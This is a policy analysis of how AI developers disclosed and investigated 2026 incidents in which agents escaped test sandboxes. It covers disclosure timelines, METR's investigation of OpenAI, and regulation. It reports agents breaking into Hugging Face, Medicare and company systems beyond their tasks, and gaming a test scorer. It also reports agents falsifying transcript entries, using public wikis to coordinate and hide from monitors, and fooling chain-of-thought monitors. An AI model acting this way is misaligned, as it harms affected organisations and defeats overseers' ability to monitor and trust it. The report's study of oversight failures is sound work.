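Leaks are a danger because a thief could learn from a collection of reports which safeguards had failed and how. Ezell and colleagues found no dedicated, secure system for sharing such material. The FRONTIER Act would restrict access to officials with a specific need to know, and the Moran bill would require Commerce to establish protective procedures. Leaving full logs with the developer until an investigator needs them would further reduce the damage from a leak. Every additional recipient still adds risk, including a state attorney general under one bill and a congressional office under the other.

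Companies have more reason to fear lawsuits and prosecution under the White House's process than under the Moran bill, because no statute protects what they tell the Force. The Force's leaders include the head of the FTC, which can penalise companies for misleading claims about safety. The Justice Department has also set up its own task force to organise civil and criminal enforcement involving AI and to act as its main contact with the White House group, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). A cautious lawyer would advise a developer to tell the Force as little as possible. The Moran bill's shield addresses this concern, but it also stops regulators from acting on some of what they learn.

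Ezell and colleagues also warn that the agencies receiving reports may lack the technical skill to investigate them. The discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have given the government's AI testing centre $100 million a year, which would pay for some of that skill. Officials could also require developers to analyse incidents by a standard method and then check the results, which takes fewer experts than doing all the analysis themselves. In an early European case, OpenAI notified the European Union's AI Office of the Hugging Face attack, and the office found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta.

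## Do developers disclose promptly when no law compels them?

A legal duty to report would change little if developers already disclosed incidents quickly. The events of 2026 provide a partial test of whether they do, because American law left most of these decisions to the companies. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, quotes the founder of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, as saying that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover such events. The European Union's AI Act may have required companies to report some of them.

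How promptly OpenAI disclosed incidents varied across three cases. It announced its part in the Hugging Face attack one day after discovering it. It took about four weeks to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached the Medicare portal, and it confirmed a third case only after Reuters had reported it.

Each case has two delays: the time the developer took to discover the event, and the time it then took to tell anyone. Blank cells mark missing dates.

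| Case | When it happened | When the developer knew | When affected parties heard | When the public learned | Who brought it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 8–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July (the attack); 21 July (OpenAI's role) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | By 24 September | Australia's prime minister |
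| OpenAI: German-language wiki | From mid-May, for about two months | | | Early September | Outside researchers and Reuters |
| OpenAI: test run by Irregular | | 29 July | By 4 August | 4 August | OpenAI |
| Anthropic: first three break-ins | From April | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Anthropic: fourth break-in | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September | Anthropic |
| Meta: test run by Irregular | | | | August | Meta |
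| Google: Gemini, test run by Irregular | May | | | September | *The Wall Street Journal* |
| UK AISI: its own tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models | From 25 July | 3 August (OpenAI) | | 4 August | UK AISI |

### How long each step took

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered a security incident. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried that the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to their own agents. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. OpenAI made this public on 21 July.

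Discovery therefore took about nine days, and disclosure took one day. This is the fastest disclosure in the table, but OpenAI had little to gain from silence because Hugging Face had already made the attack public and its investigators had come across the name of an OpenAI server.

No such pressure existed in the Medicare case. An OpenAI agent accessed non-public Medicare statistics on 18 June, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). It was working on a health research task, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). OpenAI had logged the breach by 12 August and wrote to a public tip-off inbox on 10 September, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed the breach publicly about two weeks later.

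The email came 84 days after the breach. OpenAI was unaware of the breach for up to 55 of those days and knew about it for at least 29. Those 29 days are hard to excuse, because OpenAI had been through the Hugging Face affair three weeks before they began and knew how much interest such events aroused.

In UK AISI's case, the tester controlled the timing. On 25 July, the institute began a test in which it deliberately gave agents internet access and turned off the filters that normally block hacking. OpenAI (2026) says the institute's monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on 28 July and its staff contained the activity within about an hour. They counted 19 events in which models went beyond the test, two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another developer's models.

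In one of its two events, GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public view, and registered accounts with outside internet services. In the other, it made a server holding attack code reachable from the internet, although the set-up did not work. The institute had named the networks the agents could attack but had not explained how they could use the open internet, and it considered this omission a possible cause.

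UK AISI, a public body with no product to sell, took six days to inform OpenAI, whose model was involved. It told the company on 3 August and published the next day. A six-day delay does not by itself suggest concealment, since someone has to work out what happened, but a delay of a month needs a better explanation.

### Anthropic's search of its own records

Anthropic disclosed its first three break-ins six days after identifying them, but it had not been looking for them before OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how staff began on 23 July to review all 141,006 cybersecurity test runs in which they thought Claude could have reached the internet. They found suspicious runs on the first day and stopped all cybersecurity tests, and by the next day they had identified three incidents.

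Only six of the 141,006 runs were involved, all of them capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. In four of the six, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company, whose web address matched the name of the fictional target, and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. The model recognised in all four runs that the system was real and continued anyway.

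In the fifth run, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. In the sixth, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. The model stopped when it concluded that the company was unrelated to the exercise.

The earliest of these incidents happened in April, so evidence of it had been in Anthropic's files for about three months. Anthropic later said that it had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but had generally run only automated checks on a sample of transcripts afterwards. The largest gap was in tests run by outside partners.

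The July search had a gap too. Anthropic had relied on AI agents for it because there were so many transcripts and the company wanted to disclose quickly, and the agents missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found these runs in August while assembling transcripts for METR. One contained the fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Preparing for an outside review had therefore improved the search before METR began its investigation.

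Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. These included many tests unrelated to hacking, as well as training environments and the logs of subordinate agents. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

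This is a much better basis for confidence than the July search, since the scan recovered every known case. But its second stage relied on a Claude model to judge what other Claude models had done, and that judgement can fail. Anthropic found in testing that a separate set of monitors, which read a model's chain of thought, would have missed the PyPI incident because Mythos 5's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. The result also does not rule out milder cases, and Anthropic disclosed several in October, including the visa applications and the false police tip.

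The speed of the July announcement also led Anthropic to give an explanation that it later withdrew. It said at first that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had thought they were in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September, after its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript with altered evidence. Making it clearer that the internet was real did not meaningfully change what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed, and attributed the mistake to its wish to disclose quickly.

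The Frontier Model Forum's warning about premature reports was therefore right about explanations. The facts in the July post about which models had entered whose systems, and when Anthropic found out, did not need correcting, though the list of incidents grew. The affected organisations could start repairing their systems in July without knowing what the model had believed.

### Warnings that reached the wrong people

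OpenAI had evidence of trouble well before the attack on Hugging Face, but the employees who had it did not always recognise its importance or pass it on. In May, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another in Artifactory, an internal service that supplied them with software packages. By 26 May some had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both the notes and the internet access at about that time. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who dealt with a related security incident in July did not know about the notes or understand their significance.

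On 27 June a monitoring tool detected agents probing the research network. Responders traced this to a cybersecurity test and noticed the improvised message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had brought Artifactory down, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI reported the flaw to the software's maker on 6 July. It resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents regained access to the internet the next day.

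These dates make it hard to say when OpenAI "knew". Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, stresses that the company was unaware of the breach itself until a week after it happened. But some employees had seen unauthorised internet access seven weeks before the breach. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. With an earlier response, OpenAI might have had a near miss to report instead of an attack.

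Better monitoring can shorten this kind of delay. UK AISI noticed its runaway agents within three days because it was watching the network during the test. The January break-in went unnoticed for about seven months in an environment that Irregular had built and that neither company was watching closely enough. The July break-ins showed that relying on affected organisations to notice is a poor substitute for monitoring by the developer.

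### Cases that outsiders brought out

The clearest case of a developer that knew about an incident and kept quiet involves DseWiki, a largely dormant German wiki about programming that anyone can edit. From mid-May, OpenAI's agents used it as a message board for roughly two months, making more than 15,000 edits and exchanging tips on cheating in tests, hacking and hiding from human monitors. When moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent directed the others to a backup page.

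Sydney Von Arx, who runs the non-profit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd found the edits in late August while searching for signs of unauthorised agents, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI agents allegedly hijacked a German programming wiki in May*. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. The researchers also found that visitors with known links to OpenAI had come to the site shortly before the editing stopped, and inferred that OpenAI's staff had discovered the agents and shut them down. If so, OpenAI had known since about mid-July, but it has not said when it found out.

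Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation. That denial does not address the allegation as Nolan describes it, which concerned pressure from executives to keep quiet.

More sites soon came to light. *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* (midian182) reports that agents had left messages in more than ten other places, including a school chemistry wiki, university link shorteners and the personal pages of Polish technology workers. The activity resembled spam more than hacking. OpenAI said its broader review had found nothing comparable to the Hugging Face breach in severity or scale. Fortune (2026) pointed out that outside researchers, not the company, were uncovering the full extent of the problem.

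Journalists had already learned of other cases from inside the company. Reuters' *OpenAI uncovers more AI agent breakouts as hacking probe widens* reports that, around the end of July, three unnamed sources told the agency that OpenAI's investigators had found more agent breakouts in logs from earlier in the year. CTech's version of the report adds that one source described the incidents as limited and did not believe that any of these agents had left OpenAI's own network. A spokesperson referred Reuters to a public statement that the company was reviewing "broader activity from our models". That statement was accurate, but a website's owner would not have known from it to check for OpenAI's agents.

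The break-ins involving Google's Gemini happened in May and were confirmed in September, so the delay of nearly two months reported in the press is presumably counted from when Google found out.

### What the dates can establish

The dates are good evidence that a developer can disclose within days. Anthropic told its testing partner and began contacting affected organisations three days after identifying the July incidents, while it was still investigating. The dates also show that one company's practices can vary widely within a few months, so a customer or regulator cannot use a developer's best disclosure to predict its next one.

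The delays in the table cannot show how often developers stay silent. The table covers only incidents that came to light, leaving out those that companies successfully concealed or that no one has noticed, so the true average delay is probably longer. The wiki, Gemini and other late revelations prove that undisclosed cases existed, but they give little indication of how many remain.

The cases also influenced one another. OpenAI's announcement on 21 July led Anthropic to begin its search two days later. On 27 July Anthropic told Irregular what it had found, and on 29 July Irregular told OpenAI about a similar break-in by OpenAI's models, in which a fictional target again shared its name with a real website. OpenAI published that case on 4 August, and Meta disclosed its case later that month. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* confirms that Irregular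 had overseen the tests behind incidents at all four companies.

These four disclosures should therefore not be counted as independent decisions to be open. Several of the incidents had a common cause, and once one developer had disclosed its incident, the others had reason to expect that theirs would become public too. With fewer disclosures that month, Anthropic might have reported more slowly or never searched for incidents. Still, disclosure had the benefit of prompting further discoveries, and Anthropic urged other developers to carry out similar reviews.

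A larger count gives a similar picture. Manifold Security, which sells AI security products, keeps a ledger of 59 publicly reported incidents between July 2025 and September 2026. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. That includes the time taken to detect the incident, so it can't be read as a measure of secrecy. Like the smaller count, it omits incidents that were never made public. Manifold also found that 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause and only 12% gave the exact model and version.

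### How the companies explain the delays

OpenAI's main explanation for its silence about the wiki is that it had classed the matter as research, as SiliconANGLE summarises it. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduces a statement in which the company says it had historically treated misalignment as a research question, to describe in system cards and similar publications. The company says it treated Hugging Face as a security incident because the attack affected both companies' security, so it followed the usual procedure of notifying the victim and going public.

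OpenAI also considered the wiki activity similar to behaviour it had already described, and argued that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such events. The first point is partly fair, since OpenAI had published examples of agents using the internet in unintended ways. But the wiki's moderators could not have learned from them whose agents were editing their site, and similar coordination was behind the attack on Hugging Face.

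The lack of a standard explains some inconsistency, but a company does not need one to write to a website's owner. In mid-September, OpenAI revealed six more incidents and updated its framework for reporting misalignment (Gibson, 2026, *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework*). It did so within two weeks of the wiki becoming public, which suggests that the lack of a framework had been due more to priorities than to difficulty.

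OpenAI apologised for the Medicare case. SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) reported on 29 September that the company would send its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to a parliamentary committee in Sydney. Kwon told the hearing on 6 October that OpenAI's response was "not good enough" and that the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information".

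Kwon called the breaches accidental and "not super sophisticated", and OpenAI said that its agents had not reached personal health records. Kwon promised that in future the company would notify affected parties immediately and then update them regularly. OpenAI is also reviewing its agents' tests as far back as November 2025, so more past incidents may emerge. Kwon said the company would support mandatory reporting of breaches, in Australia and elsewhere.

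Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure for the missing isolation controls that led to the break-ins. He said the fix was simple and took less than a day, but he has published few technical details. If the repair was that easy, the fault stayed open from January to July because nobody had noticed it.

### Legislators and prosecutors ask for more

After the Hugging Face attack, two Democratic members of the House, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, wrote to OpenAI asking whether it knew of any similar cases, which no statute required it to disclose. Ryan said the company refused to answer. When the wiki came to light, he promised hearings if his party won the House in November.

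The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, asked whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress while answering the EU, and whether this proved the need for compulsory reporting. It would be strong evidence of that need if OpenAI had told the Commission, which has legal powers, what it withheld from members of Congress who could only ask. But the Commission would not say when the report arrived, and OpenAI may have sent it only after Reuters began asking questions.

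Two senators opened their own inquiries in September. Josh Hawley, a Republican, gave OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, until 1 October to answer 16 questions about the Hugging Face breach and the company's response. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote on 9 September and asked for answers by 24 September. According to midian182, Blumenthal's questions covered earlier containment failures, the websites that agents had used to coordinate, and the limits OpenAI had placed on outside investigators. He also asked whether changes to OpenAI's Astra model made its behaviour harder to monitor.

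California went further and sued OpenAI. Lecher (2026), in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and filed the case in November. Bonta is suing under the state's Unfair Competition Law, a general statute against unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices, and seeks civil penalties and changes to how OpenAI operates. He alleges that the company knowingly tested a dangerous product without proper oversight and misled the public about it. He also said that OpenAI had failed to provide detailed information on dozens of other incidents.

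## Can an evaluator that depends on the developer investigate freely?

One of Senator Blumenthal's questions to OpenAI was about the limits it had placed on outside investigators. The three investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR. OpenAI let them into its offices while its own inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face was still under way. The investigators and OpenAI published separate findings on 26 August 2026. OpenAI supplied nearly all the evidence the investigators examined, so the case is a good test of how much an evaluator can learn when it depends on the company under investigation.

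### What the investigators found

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe a cybersecurity test in which OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. The test, ExploitGym, is a capture-the-flag exercise in which an agent must use one specified software flaw to reach hidden text, called the flag. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them communicated on an improvised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face.

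The agents apparently wanted to understand the test's automated scorer. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw, which means many agents had impossible tasks. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags anyway. But they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way, which OpenAI had not set it up to do. They hoped that data held by Hugging Face would show them how the scorer worked, and stealing answers seems to have mattered less to them.

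The agents' chains of thought show that many recognised the attack as outside their task and took part anyway. The investigators found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but the agent never did. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market.

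### The terms

On 29 July the investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions:

- which models took part, and whether OpenAI used them internally, only for testing, or meant to release them;
- what instructions the agents had received;
- what the agents did, and in what order;
- how they reasoned, and how their reasoning changed;
- whether they took active steps to conceal their actions;
- whether and how they collaborated;
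- whether the nature of the ExploitGym test contributed to the behaviour.

OpenAI asked for the question about ExploitGym. The other six resemble questions that METR had proposed in July for investigations of this kind.

OpenAI also set the start and end dates. It told the investigators that a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory, the internal package service, on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face came on 13 July. The investigators had no mandate to check the first date. The second has better support, since Hugging Face reports cutting off access that day and the transcripts are consistent with this.

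The original plan allowed two days on site, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, so they had six days in all. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

As usual, METR took no payment but accepted free computing credits. It estimates that the investigation used about $400,000 worth, all to run OpenAI's models on the evidence. OpenAI also raised the investigators' usage limit tenfold, to 400 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) a minute. Without the credits and the higher limit, the investigators could not have got through the data in six days.

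OpenAI agreed at the outset that METR and Redwood could publish the general scope and terms of the arrangement. OpenAI could redact any other non-public information, which covered most of the transcripts' contents. It also allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning.

### What the agreement left out

The August investigation's most important omission is the cause of the behaviour. METR's July proposal had included questions about how the behaviour arose in training, how a developer could correct it, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigation covered none of these. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why the agents followed requests they found on the message board.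 If so, a tighter sandbox would not remove the tendency, and OpenAI would also have to change how it trains its models. The investigators could not follow up this promising lead.

The question OpenAI added has a reasonable answer. An impossible task gives an agent a reason to look for ways to cheat, and a task about existing software leads it to a package service, where these agents found one another. But without an account of the training, readers learn more about how the test contributed to the behaviour than about how OpenAI did.

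The dates excluded a good deal as well. OpenAI had already said publicly that agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and that they went on breaking into its own infrastructure after 13 July. The agreement also left out:

- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and whether the filters it had switched off for the test would have prevented the attack;
- the extent of the security breach;
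- whether the agents attacked other organisations for reasons unconnected with Hugging Face;
- how well OpenAI conducted its own investigation, and whether its planned repairs would be effective.

The investigators also did not check OpenAI's account of events. They did not see the company's report before publication, although OpenAI writes in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the investigators' assessment informed its analysis. The two reports appeared on the same day, so readers could easily have taken one as an endorsement of the other.

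A narrow brief is partly defensible, because three people with six days had trouble covering the seven questions they had, and measuring a security breach takes other skills. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike, among others, to validate key findings. But CrowdStrike was OpenAI's adviser, and OpenAI had also decided how many days the outsiders would get. The brief excluded most of the questions that would determine whether the company was at fault, such as why its monitoring did not stop the test.

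### How wider access changed the findings

The investigators' record of their three visits shows how much their conclusions depended on the data they had at the time.

| Visit | Transcripts available | Message-board entries available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | About 150,000, then 1.2 million late on the last day | A partial draft without confident conclusions |
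| 5–6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million | Approximate times for the agents' actions; evidence that most of the attack was missing from the transcripts |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | A detailed chronology; discovery of falsified records; a new check on coverage |

The entries far outnumber the messages because agents split files into hundreds or thousands of fragments to post them.

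OpenAI put together the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as references to Hugging Face's internal systems or to the vulnerabilities the agents had used. A search like this finds more of what the searcher already knows about. On 3 August the investigators asked for broader data, but offered to continue with the existing set if they could describe its gaps. OpenAI accepted, saying it would need substantially more time to assemble everything they wanted.

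During the second visit, the evaluators tested how complete the set of transcripts was. They drew 100 messages from the board at random, judged that 15 concerned the attack, and could trace only three of those to their transcripts. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and traced six. The sample was too small for a useful estimate, since three out of 15 is compatible with a true share anywhere between about 4% and 48%. OpenAI then repeated the test with 2,000 messages. About 300 clearly concerned the attack, and it traced 25% of them, which narrows the range to roughly 20–30%. After allowing for authors its search had missed, OpenAI put the share at about 30%. A report based on those transcripts would have lacked about 70% of the agents' activity in the attack.

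OpenAI deserves credit for confirming the problem in its own larger sample and inviting the investigators back to work on a more complete set. This time it used a simple selection rule. It searched the ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July for the name of the storage area that served as the main message board, followed by the two letters with which agents began their messages. The search found 1,196 transcripts, 1,074 from the internal research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. Together with the earlier set, which partly overlapped, this gave the investigators about 1,300. The rounded figures imply that roughly 100 of the first 285 did not match the new search, so even the better rule missed some transcripts that OpenAI had originally flagged.

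The new transcripts changed the findings considerably. Until the third visit, the investigators had thought a recurring word in the messages referred to a stage of one of the agents' joint projects. It was actually the name of an agent, usually one that had assigned hundreds of tasks to others. The investigators also learned that agents had falsified entries in their own transcripts, which an earlier search for deception had missed. About 7% of the transcripts contained such entries. All the ones they found were small tests, but they could not rule out subtler cases. If OpenAI had held them to the original two days, the public would probably have read a much vaguer account of how the agents organised themselves, and nothing about the falsified entries.

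### How complete the final set was

To find out what was still missing, the investigators drew a new random sample of 100 messages, excluding files, from 7 to 13 July. They had an AI agent search the transcripts for the point where someone wrote each message. It found the exact action for 93, identified a likely author for six more, and found no author for one. These counts come from the text of the appendix. The rows of the accompanying table add up to 101, perhaps because one message appears twice, but the difference is too small to matter.

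The best estimate is therefore that agents in the dataset wrote 99% of the messages. If *q* is the true share of messages written by agents outside the dataset, a random sample of 100 would contain no more than one such message with probability (1 − *q*)<sup>100</sup> + 100*q*(1 − *q*)<sup>99</sup>. This falls to 2.5% when *q* is about 5.4%, so the 95% confidence interval for coverage runs from about 94.6% to just under 100%. Wijk and colleagues put coverage at "well over 95%", which is likely, but the sample alone does not quite establish it. The board held at least 63,000 messages, excluding files, so a gap of 1% would be about 630 messages and a gap of 5.4% about 3,400.

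The investigators believe that restarts of the agents' computing environments wiped some records, and that some of the transcripts they had end too early. If only the 93 messages with an exact match count as covered, the interval runs from about 86% to 97%. The investigators estimate that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Kahn asks why OpenAI did not preserve about 10% of the logs, a figure that presumably comes from this estimate. However, the estimate describes what the investigators' dataset lacked, and the restarts account for part of that gap.

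The check offers real but incomplete protection against OpenAI handing over only some of the transcripts. Messages and transcripts are separate records, so if OpenAI had held back the transcripts of one group of agents, the sample would probably have included messages whose authors were missing from the transcripts. But both records came from OpenAI, and the investigators had only the company's assurance that it had not redacted the transcripts, though they noticed no sign that it had. An AI agent did the tracing, and the interval does not account for its mistakes.

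The sample also covers only the main message board, though agents used other channels both within Artifactory and outside it. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of their communication through Artifactory. The investigators thought this was consistent with what they had seen, but did not examine it closely. Both the search and the check could miss an agent that took part in the attack without using the board.

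The date limit also weakened the evidence. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July. By then, agents had enough control over the underlying system that altering or deleting messages was relatively feasible. The investigators think it unlikely that any agent did this enough to matter, but they could not check, because the transcripts that might show it come from the week after 13 July, which OpenAI had excluded.

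### The missing model and the AI readers

The investigators could not run the internal research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. Locking the model away may have been a sensible precaution, since it had just helped attack another company. But doing so ruled out the most informative kind of experiment, in which investigators put a model back into the same situation, change one detail and see whether its behaviour changes. According to The Decoder, METR's July proposal had asked for this access.

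An experiment of this kind led Anthropic to withdraw its first explanation of Mythos 5's conduct. The account of why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face rests largely on what the agents wrote, and nobody outside OpenAI has been able to test it with such an experiment. The agents' actions and messages fit the account, so it is probably broadly right, but it is less certain than the facts about who did what.

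The amount of text was a further obstacle. Most transcripts were very long, and many ran to several million tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours to read one million tokens. Even if every transcript were only that long, reading the whole set would take more than 30 working years. The investigators therefore delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and inspected a few passages that the agents picked out. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was also hard to follow.

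Wijk and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in this method. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early figure, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The agent that summarised this did not make clear that it was malicious and deceptive. A second agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, since the other agents on the message board had approved the plan.

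GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, so the investigators were relying on it to report on the conduct of its own copies. They did not catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had. They could have reduced this risk by giving a sample of the transcripts to another developer's model, although OpenAI might have objected to sending its secrets to a competitor.

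*Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026), by the Semafor editor, reads too much into the episode when it treats it as a failed test of the idea that people can rely on friendly AI to counter rogue AI. The investigators had no part in stopping the attack, and they write that without AI they could not have examined so much data in the time they had. They also think a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors. OpenAI limited the investigators' time. They ran twelve searches across the full set of transcripts for particular kinds of behaviour, and they did not have time to read much of the final analysis for three of them, which covered joint projects, team structures and the evasion of security checks.

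### Control over the wording

OpenAI reviewed the text several times between 2 and 24 August. It removed confidential material and also made more general comments. In response, the investigators made corrections and revised the report for structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Some of these changes may well have improved the report, since OpenAI's researchers understood the systems better than visiting investigators could. But readers cannot tell whether a given change corrected an error or made a finding sound milder.

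The cap on verbatim excerpts had a more visible effect. The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but they could publish only thirty verbatim. They paraphrased others, using brackets to mark the paraphrases and the places where they were unsure of the meaning. They left out at least one passage because they did not understand it well enough to paraphrase it responsibly. As a result, readers can check fewer of the investigators' interpretations against the agents' own words.

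OpenAI also removed some context on how it had trained and used the internal research model, and the report marks the gap. The investigators first calculated that restarts had wiped 7.5% of the agents' activity after they found the board, then settled on 3–4%, and OpenAI redacted their reasons for preferring the lower figure. That figure is plausible because the coverage check gives a similar result, but outsiders cannot assess the adjustment.

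The redaction statement at the top of the report gives much the same assurance as the one in METR's Frontier Risk Report. That assurance is useful, but it covers only the conclusions the investigators were free to draw. For instance, they had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, so the statement would not have to mention a redacted detail that mattered only to such an assessment.

### The criticism and METR's reply

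Peter Wildeford thinks OpenAI's terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. Fortune (2026) reports that he compared it to an air-crash inquiry that begins after someone has destroyed the wreckage and gives investigators only days to read a mass of records. He is right about the time, but the wreckage comparison is less exact. Most of the transcripts survived, and OpenAI says it encrypted the main model, not that it deleted it, so an investigator with legal powers might still be able to examine the model.

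Others object mainly to the scope. Rep. Casar wrote in a follow-up letter to OpenAI, published by his office, that he was "deeply concerned" about the scope, and pointed to the message boards of May and the break-ins after 13 July. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena, question the whole arrangement. As far as they know, everyone who has examined the incident did so at OpenAI's discretion. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony and call on outside experts such as METR.

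METR's reply is partly that the alternative was worse. If it had refused the terms, the public would have had OpenAI's report and nothing to compare it with. The investigators think it is very valuable for a developer to bring in outsiders early, while its own staff are still working out what happened. They praise OpenAI for sharing more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and answering their questions during an unusually busy period, and they call the exercise an excellent precedent. What they published was also unflattering to OpenAI. Casar's letter cites the figures of 1,200 and 700 agents as evidence that the incident was far larger than OpenAI's first disclosures had suggested.

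The sequence of visits also counts in METR's favour. The investigators wrote in each of their first two drafts that the data were incomplete, and each time OpenAI invited them back. Whatever OpenAI's reasons were, a company that wants a credible outside report has some cause to avoid one that lists large gaps. An evaluator without legal powers can use that motive to get better evidence on the questions it is already allowed to ask. Nothing suggests that it helped the investigators widen the questions, and the three topics from METR's July proposal stayed out of scope to the end.

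The other part of METR's reply is about future incidents. The investigators knew that their report might give developers a reason not to invite outsiders next time. They acknowledge that this, along with METR's need for good working relationships with companies, affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their substantive claims. The concern is legitimate, because a developer under no legal duty can refuse to let outsiders investigate. But it also means that OpenAI could influence the text without asking for anything. The investigators do not identify the judgement calls it affected, so readers cannot correct for them.

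The exercise's value as a precedent depends on what the next developer copies from it. If that developer also hands over transcripts and allows repeated visits, outsiders will learn a great deal about what its agents did. But it could just as easily reserve the right to choose the questions and dates, then cite a METR report as proof of independent scrutiny.

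## Do wider access terms or licensed auditors remove that dependence?

Anthropic offered METR wider terms two weeks after the Hugging Face reports appeared. When it disclosed its fourth break-in on 9 September, it announced that METR would investigate its incidents. Reuters' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* gives the main terms. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended if both sides agree. METR may read transcripts from outside the incident period and interview employees, whom Anthropic allows to share confidential information.

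These terms address two of the weaknesses of the OpenAI investigation, which was limited to a fixed period and had to be finished in six days. An investigator who can read earlier transcripts can look for milder forms of the same behaviour and try to establish when it began. Employees who can speak freely can mention records that an outsider wouldn't know to request.

The extension clause gives METR less security. Either side can decline to continue after eight weeks, so if METR found something troubling in the seventh week, it would need Anthropic's consent to investigate it beyond the eighth.

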